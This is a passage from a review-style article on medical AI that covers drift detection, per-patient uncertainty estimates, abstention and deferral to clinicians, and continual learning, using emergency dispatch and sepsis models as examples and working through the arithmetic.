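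Chest X-rays from the same pandemic gave a different result. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examined 239,235 images from a hospital system in Mississauga, near Toronto. A detector that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19, with some delay, while the model's average AUC barely moved. The researchers conclude that measuring accuracy is a poor way to tell whether data have changed. The result is equally good evidence that a detected change in the data does not reliably indicate a fall in accuracy. The AUC was also an incomplete test, because it covered 14 findings that did not include COVID-19 and so could not show whether the model was missing the new disease.

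Kore and colleagues also show how many cases a detector may need. They replaced part of a random sample of images with images of men only. With 4,000 images in each period, the detector found a statistically significant change once they had replaced 40% of the sample. With 500 images it never did, even at 50%. It detected a 5% addition of patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% addition to detect patients over 65. A small hospital might wait months for enough X-rays to detect a change among its older patients.

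Even a harmless shift can be worth detecting, because it may invalidate a hospital's method of measuring accuracy. Suppose a model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, and staff check 90 men and 10 women each month because that used to be the patient mix. They will measure an error rate of 9.2%. If the mix reverses and they keep the same sample, they will still measure 9.2%, although the true rate is now 18.8%. Kore and colleagues give a similar example and suggest using alarms to decide when to redraw the sample.

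Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, showed most directly that an alarm can go off without any loss of accuracy. A neural network that reads X-rays turns each image into a long list of internal numbers, which its last layer combines into predictions. Many changes to these numbers cancel out. If a prediction depends on the sum of two of them, raising one by 3 and lowering the other by 3 leaves the prediction the same. The researchers altered the internal numbers of two public X-ray models in this way, without changing any outputs. An alarm monitoring the internal numbers went off in all six tests, while an alarm monitoring the outputs went off in none.

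They then distorted real X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring them or changing the contrast. The internal alarm went off in 97% of cases and the output alarm in 52%. They also used internal and output signals to estimate how much the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, would worsen. The average change in the model's predicted probabilities gave the best estimates, with about half the error of a baseline that assumed the same harm every time. Estimates from the internal signals were no better than the baseline. For losses in AUC, however, an internal signal gave the best estimates.

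Both models were mediocre on these images, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, and the distortions were artificial. Badea and colleagues repeated the tests on two better models and again got alarms from changes that did not change the predictions. They also found that when they shifted those models' outputs directly, the Brier score worsened but the internal alarm did not go off.

Evidence from routine use is even scarcer. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 feasibility study, finds few recent reports of monitoring systems in operation.

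### Estimating uncertainty for one patient

A predicted risk of 50% can mean that the model learned from many similar patients, half of whom died, or that it learned from almost none and has no good basis for any figure. The first kind of uncertainty is called aleatoric and, like the Bayes error, falls only with new kinds of measurement, not with more patients. The second kind, called epistemic, comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it. Predictions for out-of-distribution patients, meaning those unlike the patients in the training data, should in principle have high epistemic uncertainty.

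One way to separate the two is to check whether several models make different predictions for the same patient. An ensemble is a set of models, such as five neural networks, trained on the same data from different random starting settings. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from a single network. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one part. Developers normally turn dropout off when the model is in use. If they leave it on and run the same patient's data through the network 100 times, they get 100 slightly different predictions.

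*Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, from 2026, sets out the usual calculation. It relies on entropy, which for a yes-or-no outcome is 1 bit when the probability is 50% and 0 when it is 0% or 100%. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the separate predictions, and the epistemic part is what remains:

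epistemic = entropy of the mean prediction − mean entropy of the predictions

| Predictions from repeated runs | Mean | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Half 10%, half 90% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Half 50%, half 90% | 70% | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| All 99% | 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The first two patients have the same predicted risk, but only the second exposes a gap in what the model has learned. In the third row, the epistemic part is 0.147 before rounding, the same as the divergence between the two months in the earlier example. The formula is also the same, with runs of the model in place of months. As the last row shows, this measure can miss an unfamiliar patient, because the epistemic uncertainty is zero whenever every run returns 99%.

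Novelty detectors avoid this problem by measuring how unusual the patient's record is, without using the prediction. One type, the autoencoder, is trained to compress ordinary records into a few numbers and then rebuild them. Because of this training, it rebuilds ordinary records well and makes larger errors on unusual ones. The size of the error measures how unfamiliar a record is.

### How well do the flags work?

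Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020), in *Uncertainty estimation for classification and risk prediction on medical tabular data*, compared these methods on 21,139 intensive-care stays from the Boston hospital. They removed one group of patients, such as emergency admissions or people with a particular disease, from the training data and checked whether the model was less certain about that group than about ordinary test patients. For most groups, ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout did little better than chance. The autoencoder was better at recognising patients of an unfamiliar sex, ethnic group or type of admission. No method was good at spotting a new disease, which is the case that matters most at the start of an epidemic.

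The researchers also corrupted the data by multiplying a random input by 10 or 1,000. The autoencoder detected the corruption, but the ensembles' predictions became more certain on average. A network that has learned that risk rises with temperature will predict a risk close to 100% for a patient with a recorded temperature of 100°C, and other networks trained on the same data will tend to make similar predictions. Simple limits on plausible values would catch that reading, but not a combination of individually plausible values that never occur together.

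Two points favour the ensembles. Meijerink and colleagues measured total uncertainty, not just the epistemic part, so they were not quite testing disagreement. The ensembles also tended to be less certain about the groups for which they predicted badly. When planned admissions were missing from the training data, for example, the model was confident about such patients and predicted their outcomes well. A warning that these patients were unfamiliar would have been correct but of little use to a doctor.

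More recent work from the Valencia group fits this pattern. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Predictions for Safer Health AI Performance* (2025) used Monte Carlo dropout on a neural network that learned from quarterly batches of Mexican COVID-19 data. For each training period, the researchers set a threshold at the 95th percentile of epistemic uncertainty and flagged later patients whose uncertainty exceeded it. The flagged patients accounted for most of the errors. Among the others, F1 was higher and hardly changed, even when the training and test periods were far apart.

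The value of such a flag depends on how many patients are flagged. Suppose a model makes 100 errors among 1,000 patients and the flags catch 60 of them. If the system flags 100 patients, the error rate among the rest falls from 10% to 4.4%. If it flags 500, the rate falls only to 8%, and staff have to review half the patients. A 95th-percentile threshold also produces flags when nothing is wrong, because it is set so that about 5% of familiar patients exceed it. A dispatch centre receiving roughly 600 calls a day, the rate in the Valencia data, would get about 30 flags on an ordinary day.

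Together, the two studies suggest that disagreement between predictions identifies likely errors better than it identifies unfamiliar patients. A system that needs to recognise both would have to combine this measure with a novelty detector and basic checks for impossible values.

### Changes that stay hidden

A pure concept shift, such as a new drug that halves the risk of death from an infection, does not change the patient data a model receives. A frozen model's outputs also stay the same, so an alarm that monitors only inputs and outputs cannot detect the shift.

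A change that makes a model's predictions wrong eventually shows up in patients' outcomes, and larger changes show up sooner. Suppose a model predicts 20 deaths a month, but a new drug prevents half of them. If the model were still correct, 10 or fewer deaths would occur in only about 1% of months, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the drug prevents only a tenth of the deaths, leaving 18, chance alone would produce a count that low in 38% of months, and the hospital would need far more data to be sure that something had changed. Once outcomes are available, the software tool dashi can also map the inputs separately for patients with and without the disease. In a simulated set of 96,000 records, this exposed two years of careless coding, during which many women labelled as having gestational diabetes had low blood glucose.

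A model can also be confidently wrong about one patient. At the University Hospital of Bern, a model called BEACON warns intensive-care staff of circulatory and respiratory failure. Noori and colleagues linked its logged predictions for 212 patients to what happened afterwards. They found that predicted risk fell as the latest laboratory results became older, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. A low score could therefore reflect a lack of recent tests, and bedside staff had no way to see this.

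The student with the pulmonary embolism, from the 2024 paper on resilient AI, would have been just as hard to flag. If one in 1,000 callers with her recorded answers were in mortal danger, a well-calibrated model would put her risk at 0.1%, a total uncertainty of about 0.01 bits out of a possible 1. Repeated runs would agree, and a novelty detector would not flag a 20-year-old who is short of breath as unusual. The paper's imagined system classes her call as highly uncertain, but none of these measures would do so from those answers alone. To select a question about medication, a system would have to calculate how much each possible answer could change her risk.

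## What should a system do when it is unsure?

An uncertainty estimate helps a patient only if it changes what someone does. A system can respond to uncertainty, in roughly increasing order of disruption, by showing its uncertainty, flagging a suspect input, requesting a missing fact, withholding its prediction, or treating the case as the more dangerous kind.

### Showing doubt and questioning inputs

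The simplest response is to show a range beside the predicted risk. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of CRASH, an online calculator for people with traumatic brain injury. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it estimates a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval from 48% to 69%. The risk is high anywhere in that range. If the interval ran from 8% to 89%, a doctor would learn very little from the 59% estimate.

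A wide range of estimates does not by itself change the best immediate decision. Suppose a model runs repeatedly on the details of two emergency callers, and every run gives the first caller a risk of 1%. For the second, four-fifths of the runs give 0.1% and the rest give 4.6%, which also averages 1%. If the centre treats calls as life-threatening above a risk of 2%, neither call qualifies. But further information is much more likely to change the decision for the second caller, so that is the caller to question further. Riley and colleagues suggest calculating the share of estimates on each side of the threshold. A split of 60% to 40%, for example, might justify looking for more information.

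Riley and colleagues consulted patient groups, whose members generally wanted to know how uncertain the predictions about them were. One member recalled a consultant giving a 70% chance of survival, and thought that knowing how uncertain that figure was might have led to different treatment. But Riley and colleagues accept that uncertainty is hard to explain and that doctors should not always present it.

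People without medical training respond to a system's confidence scores. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) showed 192 people simulated results from apps that analyse skin photographs, lung sounds and movement. Some results came with a confidence score from 0 to 100, which was low if the input was unlike the training data. Participants trusted results more when the score was high and less when it was low. The scores had a smaller effect on their willingness to make a medical decision.

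The scenarios were hypothetical, and the scores matched the inputs, so the study does not show what people do when a high score is wrong. Models can easily produce such scores. On skin images from a different but similar collection, the model's accuracy fell from 92% to 74%. Park and colleagues set three detectors to accept 95% of familiar images, and the best caught only 26% of the new ones.

A system can also check whether a particular input is plausible. Sáez and colleagues would let it replace an implausible value with a likely one, as long as it tells the user and calculates how much the change affects the output. Suppose a nurse enters a temperature of 100 in a field for degrees Celsius. The nurse may have meant 100°F, which is 37.8°C, or may have mistyped a fever of 40°C. The system can calculate the patient's risk for both. If the advice is the same either way, it only needs to note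 the correction; otherwise, it should ask the nurse which temperature is right.

### Choosing the safer default

When nobody can supply the missing information, the system still has to put the case in one class or the other. Let p be the probability that a call is life-threatening, C_FN the cost of missing an emergency, and C_FP the cost of a false alarm. Treating the call as non-urgent has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Treating it as life-threatening has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, which is lower when

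p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. Of 100 calls at the threshold, 98 would be false alarms, and the rule would still be correct. With a ratio of 10, the threshold rises to 9%, and with a ratio of 200, it falls to 0.5%. The ambulance service has to judge this ratio, partly because an ambulance on its way to a false alarm cannot go anywhere else.

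The rule also needs well-calibrated probabilities. If predicted risks are half what they should be, a 2% threshold is really a 4% threshold. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a 2026 study in the UK's National Health Service, describes how researchers had to reset a threshold because live use revealed a shift in the data.

Handing a case to a person has drawbacks too. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) describes a scoring scheme that gives a correct prediction a penalty of 0, a wrong one a penalty of 1, and an abstention a fixed penalty α between 0 and 1. A model scored this way should abstain whenever its chance of being wrong is greater than α.

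The same reasoning works with unequal costs. Let a false alarm cost 1, a missed emergency 50, and a review by a nurse 0.5, and assume that the nurse always reaches the right answer. A review is then the cheapest option if

0.5 < 50p and 0.5 < 1 − p,

which means for any risk between 1% and 50%. Below 1%, the centre should send a basic ambulance without a review. Above 50%, it should treat the call as life-threatening at once.

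### The workload at a dispatch centre

The emergency service in the Valencia region handled about 239,000 calls in 2019. If a system flagged 5% of them as uncertain, staff would have about 33 extra calls a day to review or upgrade. At three minutes each, the reviews would take a little over an hour and a half each day.

Upgrading all 33 calls to life-threatening would avoid the reviews but tie up ambulances. With the cost ratio of 50, upgrading them would be worthwhile only if more than 2% of the flagged calls, or about 20 a month, were emergencies that the system would otherwise have missed.

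The reviewing load grows when the data change. Simão, Barandas and colleagues tested models that classify heart rhythms and reject recordings they are unsure about. The models rejected 10% of recordings in the training data but 30% to 50% of those in a dataset from elsewhere. The rejections had some basis, since the models' F1 had dropped from 96% to 70%. A similar three- to fivefold increase at the dispatch centre would mean 98 to 164 flags a day, or five to eight hours of reviewing.

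An epidemic could increase the number of uncertain calls just when the centre was busiest. Managers could cap reviews at, say, the 33 most uncertain calls each day. That would limit the staff's workload, but the remaining callers whose cases were uncertain would get the system's usual output without review.

### Would any of this have saved the student?

The student with the pulmonary embolism would have been hard to catch with any of these reactions. If one in 1,000 callers with her recorded answers is in mortal danger, she would have looked like a familiar, low-risk caller, so neither a detector of unfamiliar cases nor a display of uncertainty would have singled her out. Checks for faulty inputs would have found nothing, because everything staff recorded was true. Abstention could have helped, but only if something had triggered it and the person who took over had thought to ask about medication.

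The most plausible remedy is to ask about medication, which could have revealed the contraceptives. The professor who made the call might not have known the answer but could perhaps have asked the patient. A link to her health record might have provided the answer without anyone having to ask.

The answer alone might not have changed the decision. Her odds of being in danger would have to rise about 20-fold for her risk to go from 0.1% to the 2% threshold. A single risk factor may not do that, but a combination might. If recent contraceptive use, sharp chest pain and a swollen leg each independently tripled the odds, together they would multiply them by 27 and raise her risk to 2.6%.

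Whether such questions are worth asking depends on how well they separate callers. Take 10,000 callers like her, 10 of whom are in danger. Suppose a short set of questions picks out 300 callers, including 8 of those 10. With the same costs as before, the options compare as follows:

| Policy | Missed emergencies | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every call as non-urgent | 10 | 0 | 500 |
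| Treat every call as life-threatening | 0 | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Ask everyone, then upgrade the 300 | 2 | 292 | 392, plus the cost of asking |

Asking questions reduces the total loss by 108 units over 10,000 calls, so it is worthwhile only if the questions add a loss of less than about 1% of a false alarm per call. A few seconds of a dispatcher's time might meet that limit, but a long questionnaire would not. A system therefore needs to choose questions whose answers could plausibly change the decision.

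Sáez and colleagues imagine a system that treats a call as life-threatening if the caller cannot answer. At a risk of 0.1%, this is justified only if a missed emergency does more than 999 times as much harm as a false alarm, or if callers who cannot answer are in much greater danger than the rest. The second condition may well be true, for instance if the patient is too breathless to speak, but a centre would need data to confirm it.

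### A sepsis model that can decline to predict

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a neural network from the University of California San Diego that predicts sepsis 4 to 48 hours before doctors suspect it and can decline to give a prediction. It uses a technique called conformal prediction to measure how closely each new patient's data match two reference sets of examples from its training data, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. If the match is too poor, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no risk score.

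The team trained and tested COMPOSER on records of 515,720 patients in emergency departments and intensive-care units at two health systems. The system withheld predictions about 20% of the time for patients without sepsis and 8% of the time for those with it. In a typical group of patients, only about 1% of those with sepsis received no predictions during the period when a warning would have been useful.

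COMPOSER raised far fewer false alarms than an ordinary neural network. In intensive care at the second health system, it raised 0.043 per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for the ordinary network. In a 20-bed unit, that is just under one an hour instead of about six. Precision was almost the same, at 24% for COMPOSER and 23% for the ordinary network. If precision and the false alarm rate were based on the same alerts, COMPOSER would also have raised about 84% fewer correct alerts, so the two measures presumably count alerts differently. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of abstention, because COMPOSER handles missing data differently too.

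At the bedside, an indeterminate case looks much like a low-risk one, because neither produces an alert. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how users should treat the two differently. They suggest dividing indeterminate cases into types, each with its own recommendation, such as ordering more laboratory tests when too many values are missing.

Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied two emergency departments in San Diego that began using COMPOSER to alert nurses. They compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from before the change with 1,152 from the five months after it. After the change, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. A statistical model that accounted for trends and patient characteristics had forecast 11.4% without COMPOSER. The difference of 1.9 percentage points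 (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5) amounts to about 22 fewer deaths than forecast.

The actual death rate before the change was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the forecast that mortality would otherwise have risen. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, and the study was not randomised. It also did not include a version of COMPOSER that always made a prediction, so it cannot show that declining to predict saved lives.

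Staff took the alerts seriously. Nurses closed only 5.9% of them without acknowledgment, and in over half of cases they chose "Will Notify MD Immediately". Each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month on average, which probably made them harder to ignore.

A later version of COMPOSER looks for more information before raising an alert. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes the addition of a large language model that runs only when COMPOSER's score falls in an uncertain middle range. The model searches the clinical notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it, including pulmonary embolism. Separate calculators then rank the possible diagnoses. The system raises an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

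In a test on past records, this raised precision from 22.6% to 52.9%, while sensitivity hardly changed (72.9% to 72.1%). In live use over 754 emergency visits, precision was 58.2%, compared with 25.1% for COMPOSER alone, and sensitivity was the same for both. This is better evidence for seeking information than the mortality study is for abstaining, because the researchers compared the system with and without the extra step on the same patients. The extra step works only if someone has already recorded the relevant fact.

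### Deciding who should take the case

A clinician may be even less likely than an uncertain model to get a case right, so the model's uncertainty is not always a good reason to hand the case over. Learning-to-defer methods train a second model to predict, for each case, whether the AI or the clinician will do better.

The most encouraging results come from breast screening. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* describes a simulation on past mammograms in which the AI decided only when it was confident and sent the rest to a radiologist. Used alone, the AI's sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points lower than a single radiologist's, and its specificity was 2.0 points lower. The combination had 2.6 points higher sensitivity and 1.0 point higher specificity than the radiologist alone, and the AI sorted 63% of examinations by itself.

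*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a large German study of AI used in practice, in which radiologists found more cancers with AI than without. The software labelled examinations as normal or suspicious only when it was confident, and otherwise made no prediction. Google DeepMind (2023) reports that its deferral system, CoDoC, reduced false positives by 25% on a large set of British mammograms, but describes the setting as hypothetical.

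Researchers in this field usually simulate clinicians' answers. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) instead used real readings of 324 chest X-rays by up to ten radiologists, with and without AI help. Accuracy was 92.0% for the AI, 91.9% for the radiologists and 92.3% for radiologists who saw the AI's output. Ordinary learning to defer, in which the system either decides a case itself or hands it to a radiologist, reached 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. Adding a third option, in which the radiologist receives the case together with the AI's suggestion, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38% of decisions going to a person.

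That is a large gain, but the system did equally well when its only input was the name of the disease. It may have learned a fixed rule, such as always relying on the AI for one disease and on radiologists for another, without learning to recognise difficult images. A hospital could write down that rule without a second model. In two larger datasets, ordinary deferral improved accuracy and the third option improved it further, but the team had to simulate the AI-assisted readings for those datasets.

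Sun and colleagues also merged the radiologists' opinions into a single composite reader. The radiologists had not seen any message saying that a system was declining a case, so the study assumes that such a message would not affect their judgement.

### How clinicians respond to a system's doubt

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 US clinicians. Each read nine written cases of hospital patients who were short of breath because of pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or a combination of these, and decided which treatments to give. They did three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned them to see either all the AI's predictions or only those it did not withhold. The second group saw the message "the model defers to you"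 in place of each withheld prediction.

The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong. No real system could identify its own errors this accurately. The table shows the clinicians' treatment decisions for the conditions on which the AI was almost always wrong.

| | Accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
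|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI's predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions removed almost all the extra overtreatment they had caused. But clinicians still missed 42% of needed treatments, significantly more than the 31% they missed without AI. They may have taken the lack of a prediction for a disease as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Alternatively, the remaining predictions may have drawn their attention to other diseases.

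The share of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool and by 2 points among those who had. Training might therefore help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups reliably. All the clinicians did the cases without AI first, so tiredness may also have contributed to the increase.

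Errors like these greatly weaken the case for handing over. In the earlier calculation, a nurse who never made mistakes was worth consulting for any risk between 1% and 50%. Suppose instead that the nurse misses 40% of emergencies. The expected cost of a review is then 0.5 + (0.4 × 50p), or 0.5 + 20p. That is cheaper than treating the call as non-urgent only above a risk of 1.7%, and cheaper than treating it as life-threatening only below 2.4%. For nearly all uncertain calls above the 2% threshold, it would be better to send the advanced ambulance straight away. (Written hospital cases are not emergency calls, so a centre would have to measure its own reviewers' error rate.)

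Showing people an AI's uncertainty does not necessarily make them check its work more carefully. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (2026) reports an experiment in which nine physicians made 270 assessments of an AI's outlines on spinal scans. When they could see the AI's uncertainty, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Trust scores and review times are not enough to determine whether the physicians went straight to the doubtful areas or checked less.

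Clinicians also differ in whether they need to rely on AI more or less. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a 2025 study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, found that wrong AI indications led examiners to change their decisions incorrectly at a rate of 16.4%. The software did not show how confident it was, and the researchers suggest testing whether showing this would help.

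Dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, also from 2025, had nearly the opposite problem. They kept their own correct judgement in 86% of cases where the AI was wrong, but adopted its correct advice in only 10% of cases where they had been wrong. More warnings could help the endoscopists but might make the dermatologists even less willing to accept good advice.

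### Do language models ask for what is missing?

Language models can ask questions in ordinary words, but doctors report that the models often answer too readily. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a November 2026 study, trainee general practitioners in Germany described models that sounded certain and revealed their limits only when challenged. A radiologist interviewed for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) said that medical AI in general "will never say that it doesn't know".

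A system designed to gather information can do it very well. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports a study published in *Science*, in which a system called MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

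Simulated cases, however, supply clean answers on request. In an emergency call, the caller may not know what drugs the patient takes, may misunderstand the question, or may be too frightened to answer. A simulated blood test comes back at once, but in a hospital the patient may deteriorate while staff wait for the result. MAI-DxO's results show that a system can choose useful questions and interpret the replies, but not how much of its advantage would remain if the replies were vague, wrong or missing.

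Few researchers have tested what language models do when information is missing. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies from 2024 and 2025 that tested models on altered medical questions. About half used misleading details, and 39% used prompts designed to make the model fail. Only two removed information, and Chang and colleagues judged that neither resembled plausible clinical use. Ten of the 33 used multiple-choice questions, which usually give a model credit for picking an answer but none for asking a question.

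Researchers could design a more useful test by removing one decisive fact from cases like the student's and letting the model reply freely. They could then count how often it asks for that fact and how many unnecessary questions it asks first. In some cases the simulated caller should answer "I don't know", so that the test also covers what the model recommends without that fact.

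## Does a model that keeps learning do better?

A warning or a question leaves the model unchanged, so it can make the same mistake the next day. To improve predictions for later patients, developers have to update the model. An update can change anything from a single number to every weight in a neural network. Larger changes can correct more kinds of error, but they need more data and can do more damage.

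### From two numbers to a full retraining

Some shifts can be handled without the model learning anything new. In Healthcare in Europe's *Responsible deployment of medical AI*, Vallijah Subasri, who led the Toronto study of harmful data shifts, lists new laboratory assays among the changes the team found. If a new assay gives readings twice as high as the old one, developers can halve its readings before they reach the model.

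The smallest update to a model is recalibration. A common form uses two numbers, an intercept a and a slope b:

log-odds(new risk) = a + b × log-odds(old risk),

where log-odds(p) is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The intercept moves all predictions up or down, and a slope below 1 pulls extreme predictions towards the middle. In the earlier example of prior shift, where the share of ill patients fell from 10% to 2%, setting a = −1.7 and b = 1 turns a predicted risk of 30% into the correct 7%. Recalibration leaves patients in the same order of risk, so it cannot raise the AUC.

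Refitting keeps the same inputs and type of model but re-estimates all the weights from recent patients. This can correct a poor ranking, but it needs far more data. A month with 20 deaths may be enough to estimate an intercept, but not to refit a model like Duke's, which has 195 input columns. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management*, a review on diabetic kidney disease, therefore recommends updating the intercept and slope first, and retraining part or all of the model only if necessary.

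Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on new cases. The model keeps much of what it learned before, so it needs fewer new cases than a model trained from scratch. But training on new cases can also make the model much less accurate on old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This happens because the model uses the same weights for many kinds of patient, and each training step adjusts them to reduce error only on the current batch of cases.

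A model with two weights can show the effect. Suppose a severity score adds 3 points for fever and 2 for cough, so a patient with both correctly scores 5. A new treatment then makes fever alone less dangerous, so its correct score falls to 1, while the correct score for fever with cough stays at 5. If the next batch contains only patients with fever alone, fine-tuning lowers the fever weight to 1 and leaves the cough weight at 2. The model now gives patients with both symptoms a 3 instead of a 5.

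One remedy is experience replay, which stores some old cases and mixes them into each new batch. If the batch included a few earlier patients who had both symptoms, training would produce the weights 1 and 4, which fit everyone. But the hospital needs permission to keep the old records, and some of them may be out of date. Records of patients who had fever alone before the new treatment would move that score back towards 3.

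Synaptic intelligence needs no stored cases. It adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise, so that weights that mattered before are harder to change:

L = H + c × Σ over k of Ω_k (θ̃_k − θ_k)²

H is the ordinary loss, or error, on the new cases. θ_k is the current value of weight k, and θ̃_k is its value at the end of the previous round of training, so the squared difference measures how far the weight has moved. Ω_k is the importance of that weight, estimated from how much its changes reduced the error in earlier training. The constant c sets the strength of the penalty. At c = 0 the method is plain fine-tuning, and a very large c freezes every weight with nonzero importance.

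In the example, let H be the squared error on fever alone, and let c × Ω be 1 for the fever weight. Training then minimises (w − 1)² + (w − 3)², which gives w = 2. The model therefore forgets and learns half as much as it would without the penalty.

| | Score for fever alone (correct: 1) | Score for fever and cough (correct: 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 3 | 5 |
| Fine-tuning | 1 | 3 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 2 | 4 |
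| Replay of old patients with both symptoms | 1 | 5 |

The most thorough update is to retrain on everything collected so far. This protects against forgetting, but it takes the most computing time, requires the hospital to keep all its data, and gives outdated cases the same weight as recent ones.

### Ten years of emergency calls

*Deep continual learning for medical call incidents text classification* (Ferri, Lomonaco and colleagues, 2024), from the Valencia group, compared these methods on 1,982,746 real emergency calls from 2009 to 2019. Calls from 2013 are missing because the service was replacing its information system. Around that time, the service also revised its triage protocol, and many of the dispatchers changed. DistilBERT, a small language model, predicted whether each call was life-threatening from the dispatcher's note, which was typically about ten words long. The correct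 answers came from later records of diagnoses, treatments and hospital stays.

The data showed all three kinds of shift. The share of life-threatening calls fell from 42% in 2012 to 37% in 2014 and 34% in 2019. A classifier could tell notes written before the gap from those written after it with an AUC of 1. Models trained on a single year generally did worst on calls from 2014, even the model trained on that year. Something about the 2014 records made them hard to classify, and no updating method could have fully made up for it.

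The researchers compared seven strategies, treating each year as a new batch of data. After each year, they tested the model on all later years and all earlier ones, then averaged the results. The static model learned only from 2009 data. A model trained on all ten years at once served as an upper limit, which no service could reach because it requires data from the future.

| Strategy | Training data | F1, later years | AUC, later years | Recall, later years | Precision, later years | F1, earlier years |
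|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static model | 2009 only | 0.648 | 0.811 | 0.808 | 0.545 | 0.689 |
| New model each year | Latest year | 0.674 | 0.780 | 0.718 | 0.644 | 0.675 |
| Continual fine-tuning | Latest year, starting from last year's model | 0.682 | 0.814 | 0.743 | 0.638 | 0.687 |
| Synaptic intelligence | As above, with the penalty | 0.680 | 0.823 | 0.730 | 0.646 | 0.683 |
| Experience replay | Latest year and stored cases | 0.675 | 0.789 | 0.732 | 0.635 | 0.689 |
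| Cumulative training | All years so far | 0.676 | 0.811 | 0.745 | 0.628 | 0.696 |
| Joint training | All years, including future ones | 0.709 | 0.818 | 0.724 | 0.697 | 0.712 |

Ferri and colleagues conclude that continual learning is effective and recommend continual fine-tuning, which does well on later years and takes little compute. They are right on F1, where every updated model beat the static one on later years, but the advantage is much less clear in the other columns.

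### Better learning or a better threshold?

The static model and continual fine-tuning had almost the same AUC on later years, so they ranked calls about equally well, but the static model flagged more calls. If 350 of 1,000 calls were life-threatening, roughly the proportion in the later data, the static model would flag about 519 calls and catch 283 of the emergencies at the reported rates. Continual fine-tuning would flag about 408 and catch 260. The static model would therefore catch 23 more emergencies but also raise 88 more false alarms.

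Which model is better depends on how bad a missed emergency is compared with a false alarm. If missing one emergency is worse than raising about four false alarms, the static model did better as it stood. At the ratio of 50 used earlier to illustrate a dispatch centre's choices, the static model would be far better. F1 does not take this ratio into account.

The static model's errors also changed in a way that suggests its threshold had become too low. Recall rose from 0.747 on earlier years to 0.808 on later years, while precision fell from 0.647 to 0.545. The model flagged a larger share of both the emergencies and the other calls, whereas a model that had only become worse at interpreting the new notes would have missed more emergencies. Recalibration or a new threshold might have corrected this with very little effort, but the study did not include a recalibrated static model.

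It is hard to work out from averages how much of the gap a new threshold would close. If the scores of urgent and non-urgent calls followed two bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.811 could reach an F1 of about 0.66 at best, so most of the gain would come from learning. But continual fine-tuning reached an F1 of 0.682 with an AUC of 0.814, which would be impossible under that assumption, so the assumption does not fit these networks.

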